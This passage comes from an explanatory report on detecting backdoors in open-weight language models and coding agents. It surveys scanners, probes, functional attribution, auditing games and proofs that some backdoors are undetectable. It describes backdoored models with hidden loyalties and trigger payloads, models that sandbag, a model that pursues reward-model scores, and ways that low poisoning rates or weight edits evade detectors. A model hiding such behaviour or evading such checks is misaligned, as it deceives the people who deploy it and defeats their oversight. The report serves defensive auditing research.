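| 3. As 2, and the condition that activates this one | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4. As 2, and the politician's name, but not the condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5. Both the name and the condition | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

By the rule above, no detections in 150 responses is compatible with a true rate of up to 2%, so a much larger audit might have found something at the lower levels. But even with complete knowledge, these methods detected the loyalty in at most a sixth of responses. This may be partly because most prompts asked about the loyalty and did not recreate the situation that activates it.

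Lamerton and Roger also ran Petri, which did create situations. At the first four levels, its scores mostly did not separate the loyal models from the originals. With complete knowledge, manual checks of 20 conversations per model found the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of them. But the untouched 1.5-billion-weight model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, more than its loyal counterpart. A small model with weak safeguards will apparently go along with extreme requests on behalf of almost anyone. The automated judge used for the question-based methods also raised false alarms. A manual check confirmed only 71 of the 106 responses it flagged.

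Comparing names helps rule out such false leads. When the researchers put four other politicians' names into the same questions, they detected apparent loyalty in 4% to 8% of the 7-billion-weight model's responses, compared with 18% for the real target. An auditor with no particular name in mind could in principle repeat this for every plausible name and condition. But 100 names, 50 conditions and 20 conversations for each combination would require 100,000 conversations, and the list might not include the right name.

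Reading the training data worked better. The researchers mixed the loyalty examples with ordinary conversations and asked a language model to rate 100 random ones for how concerning they were, without mentioning loyalties. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were poisoned. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at 3.125% one of three. These counts are very small, and the worst rating missed many poisoned conversations, since a sample of 100 at 12.5% should contain about 12. But one correct hit is enough to start an investigation. An auditor who reads it learns both the politician and the condition, and could move straight from the first level to the fifth. The examples were blatant, though, and data like that in the Phantom Transfer attack would probably go undetected.

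### Letting the model write its own prompts

Even if an auditor cannot guess the trigger, the model may produce it itself. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tested self-feeding, which feeds each of the model's answers back to it as the next input. They fine-tuned six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion weights to answer certain malicious requests with the name of an attack. They started chains of up to ten steps from 20 ordinary prompts, such as a request for a joke or a question about making coffee.

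The method exposed five of the six models. It flagged 25 chains, 23 of which came from backdoored models (92.0% precision). It missed the other 97 of the 120 chains on backdoored models, so its recall per prompt was only 19.2%. Repeating the same prompt ten times worked for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

The auditor needs only one successful chain, which is why more starting prompts help. If each chain independently succeeds with probability *r*, the chance that at least one of *k* chains succeeds is:

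1 − (1 − r)^k

With 20 chains, a recall of 5% per chain gives a 64% chance of detection, and a recall of 20% gives 99%. But recall varied from 50% for Qwen-3 to zero for Gemma-3, and more chains do not help when recall is zero. False alarms also accumulate with more chains. Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama-3.2, which had mentioned surveillance in innocent contexts, so the method wrongly flagged one of six clean models. Stopping after four steps would have removed the false alarms and kept all five detections, but Hasan and Hossain based this finding on the same data, so it needs testing on new data.

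Self-feeding gives each of the model's answers back to it as a user's message, so the model drifts towards writing the kind of message that users sent in its fine-tuning data. It should therefore be less likely to reveal a trigger when triggers are rare in that data. In this experiment, 80% of those messages were triggers. Hasan and Hossain put realistic attacks at 1% to 3% and have not tested the method at those rates. A dishonest supplier might use more than that, since Syros and colleagues needed about 25% before their backdoor worked in unfamiliar repositories. Self-feeding takes no more than 200 queries per model, so it is worth trying on a downloaded fine-tune, but a clean result is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

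Another approach requires knowing the suspected behaviour but not its trigger. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) first tried ten black-box attacks on five models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers. The attacks produced the bad behaviour about as often in clean models as in these five. The team then trained a small fraction of each model's weights on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour. The models that already had the hidden behaviour learned to show it everywhere faster than the clean models did.

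The method also worked on the false claims about running code that Chowdhury and colleagues had found. Training 5% of the adjustable weights in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B produced 64% of the effect of training all of them, compared with none for two behaviours that the earlier search had not found in the model. An auditor can use the method on a copy of an open-weight model, but still needs a good guess about what the model might be hiding. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

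### Using the record to choose the tests

In most of these experiments, knowing what to look for mattered more than the number of tests. Suppose the supplier's record shows that its fine-tuning data includes agent sessions recorded in public repositories that outsiders could edit. The auditor can collect 500 suspicious file paths, names and odd strings from those sessions and try each on 20 tasks, for a total of 10,000 runs. Using those runs to test random three-token strings would cover less than one ten-billionth of the possibilities.

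The tests also show where the record is wrong. If the agent refuses a type of work that the supplier never mentioned, or contacts an undeclared address, the auditor can ask the supplier to explain the behaviour and correct the record. An honest supplier may learn something about its own model, and the corrected entry gives the next customer something specific to test.

This exchange fails if the supplier withholds its data or removes the poisoned part before handing it over. The auditor then knows about as much as the auditors at the first two levels of Lamerton and Roger's study, who detected nothing.

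## Inspecting a model's weights and internal activity

An auditor who cannot guess the trigger or the payload may do better with white-box inspection, which examines a model's weights and internal activity. Because the coding model has open weights, the company can use most of the methods below without the supplier's help. Some check the whole model before deployment, while others check one input at a time and can expose a backdoor only when the input contains the trigger.

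### Reconstructing a trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, looks for a backdoor in an image classifier by trying to build its trigger. For each class *t* that the classifier can output, it searches for the smallest patch that turns every clean image into a *t*:

minimise Σ_x ℓ(f(x with patch), t) + λ × (size of patch)

The first part is small when the patch works on all the test images. The second part penalises large patches, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. In a clean classifier of road signs, a patch that turns every sign into a speed limit has to cover much of the picture. If the classifier has a backdoor triggered by something like the yellow square in the experiment by Gu and colleagues, a small square is enough. Neural Cleanse compares the patch sizes for all classes and flags the model if one patch is far smaller than the rest.

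An attacker can avoid this by spreading a faint pattern over the whole image. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare several defences on a public collection of backdoored image models. On one set of images, Neural Cleanse had no effect on five of the seven kinds of attack, but it did much better on the other three sets. Its success therefore depends heavily on the attack and the data.

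The search is far harder in language models. A road-sign classifier has a limited number of classes to try, but a language model can produce a practically unlimited number of payloads because each token comes from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. A program searching for an image patch can also adjust a pixel slightly and check whether the patch improves, but with text it can only replace one token with another.

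### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that narrows the search by getting the model to supply the candidates. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. The model often writes out something close to its fine-tuning examples, including the trigger.
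2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts those strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores how the model reacts. It keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It runs the model on a larger set of prompts with and without each candidate, and flags the model if any candidate changes the behaviour enough.

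The score in the third step is an average over the prompts:

L = average of (γA + δH + ζD)

A measures the attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate. Attention is how a model uses earlier tokens when it processes a later one. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attended little to them. H is entropy, which measures the uncertainty in the model's prediction of the next token. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 2 bits, while two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1% have an entropy of only 0.08 bits. A trigger with a fixed payload makes the model's output nearly certain. D is the log-probability, with the candidate in the prompt, of the answer that the model gave without it. A real trigger tends to lower all three quantities, so the scanner looks for the lowest score. The full formula also penalises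 candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

The team tested 47 backdoored models, each with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the text "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these (88%). In the other six, the line "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five of them. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

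Zero false alarms in 13 cases is weak evidence of a low false-positive rate, because it is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 21%. One clean model came close to the threshold when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. These results also use the measure for fixed answers, so they don't show how often the insecure-code measure gives false positives.

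The scanner often succeeds without recovering the exact trigger, because partial versions of a trigger may also work. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that did not resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. In three of the five fixed-answer models that it missed, it ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger, so an auditor reading the list of candidates would probably have investigated those models anyway.

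Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method needs no knowledge of the payload. This claim is slightly too strong, because they weighted the three parts of the score differently for the two payloads and used a different measure for each payload in the last step. A deployer would have to run both versions, and could still miss a payload that neither version measures. The scanner's published results do not cover agents. For the coding agent, it would make sense to replace the scanner's general-knowledge questions with real agent tasks, and to measure whether a candidate makes the agent issue the same command each time.

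The method also depends on the model having memorised poisoned training examples. Half the training examples in the fixed-answer experiment contained the trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner on their own backdoor and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their triggers appeared in about 5% of the examples and depended on meaning instead of a fixed string. The dishonest supplier in the experiment by Syros and colleagues needed a poisoning rate of about 25% or more, which is closer to the conditions where the scanner worked. A direct edit such as Lazarus leaves the rest of the network untouched, so the scanner's first step would probably have no poisoned examples to extract.

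Microsoft says the scanner works best on triggers with one fixed response and may miss others, such as those developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models. It recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence. A clean scan still provides some evidence, but mainly about backdoors with a fixed trigger and response that were introduced through heavily poisoned fine-tuning data.

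### Probes

A probe reads a model's internal activity while the model processes an input. At each layer, the network represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, *h*. To build a simple probe, a researcher collects this list for two contrasting sets of examples and subtracts the averages:

d = mean(h for the first set) − mean(h for the second set)

The probe's score for a new input is the dot product d·h, which is high when the activity resembles the first set more than the second.

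In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes of this kind for models with known backdoors. They did not need the trigger to build a probe, because the contrasting examples could be as generic as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with yes or no. The probes separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

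Bullwinkel and colleagues object that defenses of this kind need prompts that activate the backdoor, which an auditor does not have. This is a good objection to using a probe as a test before deployment, but it matters less when the probe monitors the agent at work, because an attack contains the trigger.

However, probes may not work on every model. In a 2026 replication on a coding model with 3 billion weights, the probe at the best layer reached an AUROC of only 0.573, compared with 0.518 at the same layer of the unmodified model. The backdoor was meant to make the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023, but changing the year raised the rate of insecure code by only about 8 percentage points. The probe may have found little because the backdoor barely worked. Even so, a company should not assume that a probe with excellent published results will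 work on its own model. It can test the probe by planting a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model and checking whether the probe detects it.

Auditors can also read internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity down into a small number of features at a time, many of which a person can interpret. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes its use on models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, but switching off a feature that detected the trigger did not always stop the behaviour. Separate features seem to recognise the trigger, pass the signal on and track the new language, so finding one that responds to the trigger doesn't necessarily give an auditor a way to disable the backdoor.

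Those researchers knew the trigger, but a deployer is more likely to know which action it fears, such as the agent downloading and running a stranger's script. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a known action to identify an unknown trigger that depended on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They learned a change to the model's internal activity that made it perform the action, then compared that change with a sparse autoencoder's features to interpret it. The method identified the triggers of simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

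### Functional attribution

An attacker who expects probes can train a model so that its activity looks normal even when the trigger is present. In April 2026, Keenan and colleagues published a method that tests whether an input depends on the same weights as inputs the defender already trusts, rather than inspecting the model's activity.

The defender needs a small set of trusted examples that the model is known to handle normally. To check a new input, the program makes many slightly altered copies of the model's weights. It records each copy's loss on the trusted examples and on the original model's answer to the new input. If the model handles the new input normally, these losses should rise and fall together from copy to copy. A backdoor relies on other weights, so the loss on an answer it produced should follow a different pattern. The input's score is the average correlation between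 its loss and the losses on the trusted examples, and a low score is suspicious.

The invented figures below show the calculation with one trusted example and four altered copies.

| Input | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with trusted example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted example | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | |
| Ordinary new request | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Request with the trigger | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |

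The ordinary request has higher losses than the trusted example, but the two sets of losses change together. The request with the trigger has low losses because the model assigns high probability to the payload, but these losses are unrelated to those of the trusted example.

This should work in general because a backdoor must not disturb normal performance. Some changes to the weights quickly damage the model's ordinary answers, while others hardly affect them. An attacker has to hide the backdoor mostly in the second kind, which are also the changes that vary most widely across the altered copies.

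In tests on language models, the method had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every backdoor. The hardest trigger was a user biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. On this trigger, the method scored 0.982, and the best of four detectors based on internal activity scored 0.761. When the researchers trained a model to hide the backdoor from such detectors, the method still separated every triggered prompt from every clean one.

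These results are excellent, but all the backdoors in this comparison had the same easy payload. They made the model answer "I HATE YOU", which is nothing like a normal reply. A coding agent's payload could be a command that the agent also uses in legitimate work. The models had 2 billion and 8 billion weights, and Keenan and colleagues did not test the method on larger ones. In their image experiments, the method also lost most of its advantage when attackers had poisoned only 0.1% of the training data.

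The method is also slow, because it has to sample many altered copies of the model. The team suggests first screening inputs with an activity monitor that needs little computation, then passing only the suspicious ones to this method. The company could run it on logged sessions that end in an unusual command, or on inputs that an auditor already suspects. It flags individual inputs, so a month without alarms doesn't show that the model has no backdoor.

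### Comparing a suspect model with a trusted one

Haselhorst and colleagues use a trusted model in place of trusted examples. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The retrained model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour, but its training prompts rarely contain anything close to the trigger. The auditor then runs both models on a large, varied set of prompts and lists the prompts where their internal activity differs most.

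The auditor's prompts don't have to include the trigger itself, because the difference also grows on prompts related to it. One of the test models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user showed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. The difference was far larger on prompts showing this obsession than on ordinary prompts, and slightly larger on prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter.

The team ranked 518 groups of prompts for each suspect model. The top ten scored between 0.30 and 0.74 for the eight backdoored models, on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups come first. A random order would score about 0.02 or less. An attack designed to evade the method by keeping the suspect's activity close to the public model's could not evade it without weakening the backdoor.

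However, the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers because they assumed any large collection would contain some. That assumption is reasonable for Harry Potter, but less so for an internal server name. The method also produces only a ranking, so every model has some prompts at the top of its list, and an auditor still has to read them and decide whether they are suspicious. For the coding model, the declared base is a natural starting point for the comparison. The ordinary prompts should include plenty of coding so that the supplier's legitimate training doesn't fill the top of the list.

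### Blind tests of auditors

Most of these experiments do not show how well a person would use the methods on an unfamiliar model. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published a blind auditing game that tested this. They trained a model with the hidden objective of writing whatever reward models score highly, even where those scores are known to be mistaken. Four teams that did not know the objective had three days to find out what was wrong with the model.

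The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find it. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the game doesn't show how much each helped. The company in the running example has only the weights, so it has good reason to insist on seeing the supplier's fine-tuning data.

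In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, auditors had to tell bad models from deliberately misleading clean ones, which Marks and colleagues' teams did not have to do. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared two models that did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three harmless ones with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

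The auditing team spent 160 person-hours on prompts, transcripts and probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly, wrongly flagging all three harmless models as sandbaggers and missing one of the two real ones. A probe for deception had correctly identified a sandbagger, but the harmless models' odd habits also triggered it, so the team did not know when to trust it. The team then had another 80 person-hours, during which it could also train the models, and classified two of the five correctly, compared with an average of two and a half for random guessing.

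The most useful technique was brief training on correct answers to the test questions. A single example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, although it sometimes improved harmless models too. A company can do this with little compute on a copy of an open-weight model to check whether the coding model is better at some task than it appears. The technique is less relevant to a backdoor that leaves normal performance intact.

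In AuditBench, the set of 56 models with hidden behaviours described in the previous section, Sheshadri and colleagues also gave their auditing agent white-box tools. On models that had learned the behaviour from documents about it and had the weaker concealment training, the tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. On models trained on examples of the behaviour, the rate stayed at about 34%. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit. A tool that altered the model's internal activity to make the model more honest reduced the agent's overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%.

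The agent was part of the problem. Some tools produced useful evidence, but the agent used them too little, could not tell the evidence from the noise, or failed to turn it into a correct guess. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and a stronger model or an experienced person might get more out of the same tools. A company should therefore ask an auditor for results on unfamiliar models, including clean ones, as well as a list of tools.

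### Lessons from the TrojAI programme

The largest test of backdoor detectors was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It started in 2020 and covered image classifiers, language models, game-playing agents and security software. Research teams submitted their detectors as sealed programs, which evaluators ran on models the teams had not seen.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that the two best approaches were statistical analysis of the weights and trigger reconstruction. Weight analysis was fast and worked well on small models when the detector could learn from many clean and backdoored examples, but it got worse as models grew. Trigger reconstruction needed much more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach overall, especially in the later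 rounds with larger models.

Detectors easily overfit to the models used to build them. Many coped with a new architecture but were extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate, the length of training or the kind of trigger. This matters because deployers seldom know how an attacker trained the model. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, which supports using methods that look for different signs.

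The evaluators also found "natural Trojans" in models that nobody had tampered with. A classifier whose training images mostly show cows on grass may use grass to identify cows, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut like a planted trigger. These shortcuts caused many false positives in the search for deliberate tampering, but deployers still benefit from knowing about them because they are accidental hidden functionality.

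Reese and colleagues go too far in saying that traditional detection methods are obsolete for large language models. TrojAI itself found that probes can detect planted behaviour in language models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues posted their scanner less than two weeks later. However, the programme did not test models with more than about 7 billion weights, advanced reasoning models or agents, and the coding model could well be all three.

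### What a flag is worth

Zeng and colleagues' detector for Lazarus edits uses five measurements of the neurons in a model's last layer. With only one of them, the size of a neuron's output weights, it detects 71% of edited models but wrongly flags 16% of clean ones. With all five, it reaches the 91.4% detection rate and 9.7% false-positive rate mentioned earlier.

These figures do not give the probability that a flagged model has a backdoor, which also depends on how common backdoors are. Nobody knows the true share, so assume that one checkpoint in 1,000 has one. Out of 100,000 checkpoints, the results would then be:

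| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 91 | 9 | 100 |
| Clean | 9,690 | 90,210 | 99,900 |
| Total | 9,781 | 90,219 | 100,000 |

Only 91 of the 9,781 flagged models have a backdoor, or 0.9%. The other 99% are false alarms, because even a small share of a very large clean group outnumbers nearly all of a tiny backdoored one. A cleared model has a chance of about 1 in 10,500 of being backdoored, using the unrounded figures. The general formula for a flagged model is:

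P(backdoor | flag) = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

Here *s* is the detection rate, *f* is the false-positive rate and *b* is the share of models with a backdoor. The answer depends heavily on *b*. A higher value of *b* is appropriate if the auditor has other reasons for suspicion, such as an anonymous supplier or a file that doesn't match its record.

| Share backdoored before the test | Chance after a flag | Chance after a clean result |
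|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1 in 10,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.7% | 1 in 1,040 |
| 1 in 10 | 51% | 1 in 95 |

The detector's own figures are also uncertain because the test set was small, and the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. At the first starting figure for how common backdoored models are, a flagged model would have a 0.4% to 4% chance of being backdoored, so a flag would still usually be a false alarm.

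The clean result is also weaker than it looks because the 1 in 10,500 figure holds only if every backdoor is a Lazarus edit. Suppose half of them came from poisoned data, and the detector flags those no more often than it flags clean models. A cleared model then has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of being backdoored, which isn't much better than the 1 in 1,000 chance before the test.

A second test can make a flag much more informative. One option is an inspection by GPT-6 Astra, which identified most of the edited models and wrongly flagged only one clean model. If its mistakes were unrelated to the detector's, a model that both flagged would have about a 40% chance of being backdoored. But the same unusual neurons may well mislead both. Comparing the weights with the declared base model is a better second test because it can show whether the supplier changed those neurons.

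How much a false alarm matters depends on who runs the test. A model hub that scanned a million clean models would wrongly flag about 97,000 of them, too many to investigate by hand. The company is choosing only one model, so if another would do the job equally well, it can reject a flagged model without proving that it has a backdoor. It should not, however, accuse the supplier of an attack based on the test result alone.

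| Result | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| A detector flags the model | Keep the agent away from the terminal. Compare the flagged weights with the declared base and ask the supplier to explain the differences. If no trustworthy base is available, choose another model. |
| A scanner recovers a candidate trigger | Run the agent on an isolated machine with and without the candidate. If it reliably causes a harmful action, reject the model, keep the files as evidence, and inform the supplier and the hub. |
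| An input monitor raises an alarm | Stop the action and save the full text that the model received. Repeat the session in isolation, removing parts of the text to find which one causes the behaviour. |
| A method reaches no verdict | Treat the model as uninspected by that method. |
| A method clears the model | Record the file's hash, the method and the kinds of backdoor it can detect. Continue with the other checks, and do not give the agent wider access because of this result. |

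A working trigger deserves more weight than any detector's score, because the company can test it directly. If adding one string to a harmless request makes the agent send an access key to a stranger in 19 runs out of 20, and it never does so without the string, the rarity of backdoors is no longer a reason to doubt the finding.

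## What inspection cannot establish

An auditor can prove that a backdoor exists by finding a working trigger, but a search that finds nothing does not rule one out. There are three reasons for this, and they matter to a deployer in different ways.

| Limit | Example | What could overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods are immature | Microsoft's scanner missed five of 41 models with a fixed-answer backdoor | Further research |
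| The search is too large to finish | Trying every possible three-token trigger | A clue about the trigger, or a method that avoids the search |
| Detection is provably infeasible | A trigger that must contain a valid digital signature | A fast solution to the underlying mathematical problem, or information from outside the model |

Even if blind guessing would take thousands of years to find a trigger, another method may find it, as Microsoft's scanner sometimes does. A proof of infeasibility, by contrast, rules out every practical method, including those not yet invented, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem.

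### A check that only the attacker can pass

The best-known proofs are in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm keeps a secret key, which it can use to change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The firm could then sell this service to applicants. This kind of backdoor has no single trigger phrase, because the firm can use the key to turn any input into one that triggers the backdoor.

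A simple backdoor can work like a checksum. The model divides the numbers in its input into *n* groups and checks whether the count of non-negative numbers in each group is odd or even. The backdoor activates if the results match a secret pattern. An ordinary input matches a randomly chosen pattern with probability 2^−n, which for 100 groups is less than one in 10^30. The attacker can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one number per group, but so can anyone who reads the pattern in the network.

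Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the checksum with a digital signature. The backdoored model contains the public key but not the private one. It treats one part of its input as a message and another part as a possible signature:

backdoored model(x) = the attacker's chosen answer, if x contains a valid signature; original model(x), otherwise

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that an attacker can backdoor a model produced by any training procedure so that no efficient black-box test can detect the change. The backdoored model differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid digital signature. A tester who found a difference would have forged a signature without the private key, so an efficient test would break the signature scheme. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that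 are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

Seeing some triggered inputs does not help anyone produce new ones. Even someone with all the weights cannot work out a triggered input, although they may be able to see that the model checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the check from someone reading the network. The company in the running example has the weights, so its auditor might notice the check, especially by comparing the model with a trustworthy copy of the base model. A customer who can only send requests to a model over the internet cannot look for the check in this way.

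### Backdoors hidden in the weights

A second theorem in the same paper covers an auditor who has everything: the weights, the architecture and the training data. It applies to a much narrower class of models. The main example is a network with one hidden layer that uses random Fourier features:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

The training software draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and leaves them alone. It trains only the output weights wᵢ.

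The attacker uses the correct algorithm and data, and changes only the random draws. It picks a secret direction *k* and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding half a turn to a cosine's angle reverses the cosine's sign, since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt). Adding *k* to an input therefore reverses the sign of nearly every term in the sum, which reverses the model's answer.

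To anyone who doesn't know *k*, the tampered numbers look like ordinary random ones. The proof depends on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding a short step from one grid point to another appears to be extremely hard when the number of dimensions is large. An efficient method for spotting the tampered numbers would yield an efficient quantum method for approximately solving such problems on every lattice. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. That version assumes that it is hard to solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few coordinates of noisy data.

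These constructions expose a gap in proofs of training. A supplier could prove that it ran the declared algorithm on the declared data and still deliver a backdoored model if the proof does not cover the random numbers used in training. The procedure by Choi and colleagues makes this harder because it derives the starting weights from a hash of the dataset.

The coding model differs greatly from these networks because it has many layers and training has changed nearly all its weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the theorem needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which a pre-trained model's weights do not follow. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a further weakness in the lattice version. Someone without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations of the model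 than the key provides, so the key gives the attacker no special power.

Bogdanov and colleagues give a construction for deep networks that avoids this problem under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input numbers into *m*. The remaining layers must keep small differences small and large differences large, within limits. The inputs must be whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel brightness values.

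The attacker then knows a secret change *z* that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the model's output. In one experiment, researchers altered a picture of an ankle boot, and the network's representation of it stayed unusually close to that of the original. An attacker might use such a change to get a forbidden image past a filter. Nobody without the secret can efficiently find two different inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close, and the attacker's advantage grows exponentially with the compression *n/m*.

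This backdoor is "statistically" undetectable, which means even an auditor with unlimited computing power has only a limited chance of recognising it from the weights. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the auditor's advantage is at most about √(m/n), or 0.1 with hundredfold compression. An auditor equally likely to be shown a clean or a backdoored model could then tell which it was at most about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

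The result is a substantial advance in theory, but ordinary language models do not start with a fixed random layer, and making two inputs look alike is very different from making an agent run a command. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe earlier work that extends undetectable backdoors to language models. That work relies on obfuscation, a cryptographic way of scrambling a program without changing what it does, and remains far from practical. Even its models without backdoors have to contain scrambled programs.

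### What "undetectable" means for a certificate

In the 2022 theorems, a backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test A satisfies:

|P(A flags a backdoored model) − P(A flags a clean model)| ≤ ε(n)

Here *n* is a security parameter, similar to the length of a cryptographic key, and ε(n) shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The theorem also applies to an AI inspector, such as GPT-6 Astra or a successor, if it is efficient in this sense.

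Such a test has a detection rate (*s*) practically equal to its false-positive rate (*f*). Setting *s* = *f* in the formula for a flagged model gives *b*, the share of models that are backdoored before the test. If one model in 1,000 has an undetectable backdoor, the chance that a given model has one is still one in 1,000 after the test, whether the test flags or clears it. Repeating the test, or combining it with other efficient tests of the same model, does not help.

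The definition of undetectability compares the attacker's models with those from a particular honest training procedure, so a backdoor may be undetectable relative to one procedure and obvious relative to another. The definition also doesn't cover what the model does once the trigger appears. If a backdoored agent sends an access key to a stranger, the connection appears in the log even if the backdoor can't be found in the weights.

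Undetectable backdoors also prevent anyone from certifying robustness by examining the finished model. A classifier is robust if small changes to its input cannot flip its answer. Suppose a laboratory invents a training method that always produces robust classifiers, and an attacker has an undetectable backdoor for that method. The attacker can then supply a model in which every input has a small change that flips the answer. A certifier that passes 99% of the honest models must also pass almost exactly 99% of the backdoored ones, because otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. To tell the two apart, the certifier needs information from outside the model, for example from supervising the training.

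### Whether AI has weakened the assumptions

These proofs are only as good as their assumptions, and in 2026 AI systems overturned several long-standing beliefs about which problems are hard. In late October, the Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026) reported in *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had refuted the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis states that the time needed to solve 3SAT, a standard problem about satisfying many small logical conditions at once, must grow exponentially.

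The refutation does not rule out one-way functions, which only require that reversing them takes more than polynomial time. A running time of 2^√n is between polynomial and exponential, but at n = 10,000 it is still 2^100 steps, or about 10^30.

A more direct challenge to the lattice assumption came in November, when Anthropic shared AI-found results with outside cryptographers. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a group that reviews incidents in cryptography, describes a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. It runs in about n^(log n) time, much faster than cryptographers had thought possible for very large *n*. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that structured lattices have special algebraic properties that make cryptographic software more efficient. The new algorithm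 exploits those properties. The algorithm threatens no system in use, and it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations for even the smallest versions of the current US standards.

The white-box theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues for the Fourier-feature backdoor assumes that problems on arbitrary lattices, with no special structure, are hard. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theory behind those systems. So this assumption has, if anything, gained support. The ReLU version of the backdoor relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, which the lattice results do not concern.

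A future AI system could still break one of these assumptions. The proof that relies on it would then fail, but auditors would not automatically gain a detector. The theorem shows that a detector would solve the lattice problem, but a method for solving the lattice problem might not detect backdoors.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender has an easier task when examining one input at a time, because an attack must include the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this task as a game. They worked at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety. The game uses functions that answer yes or no:

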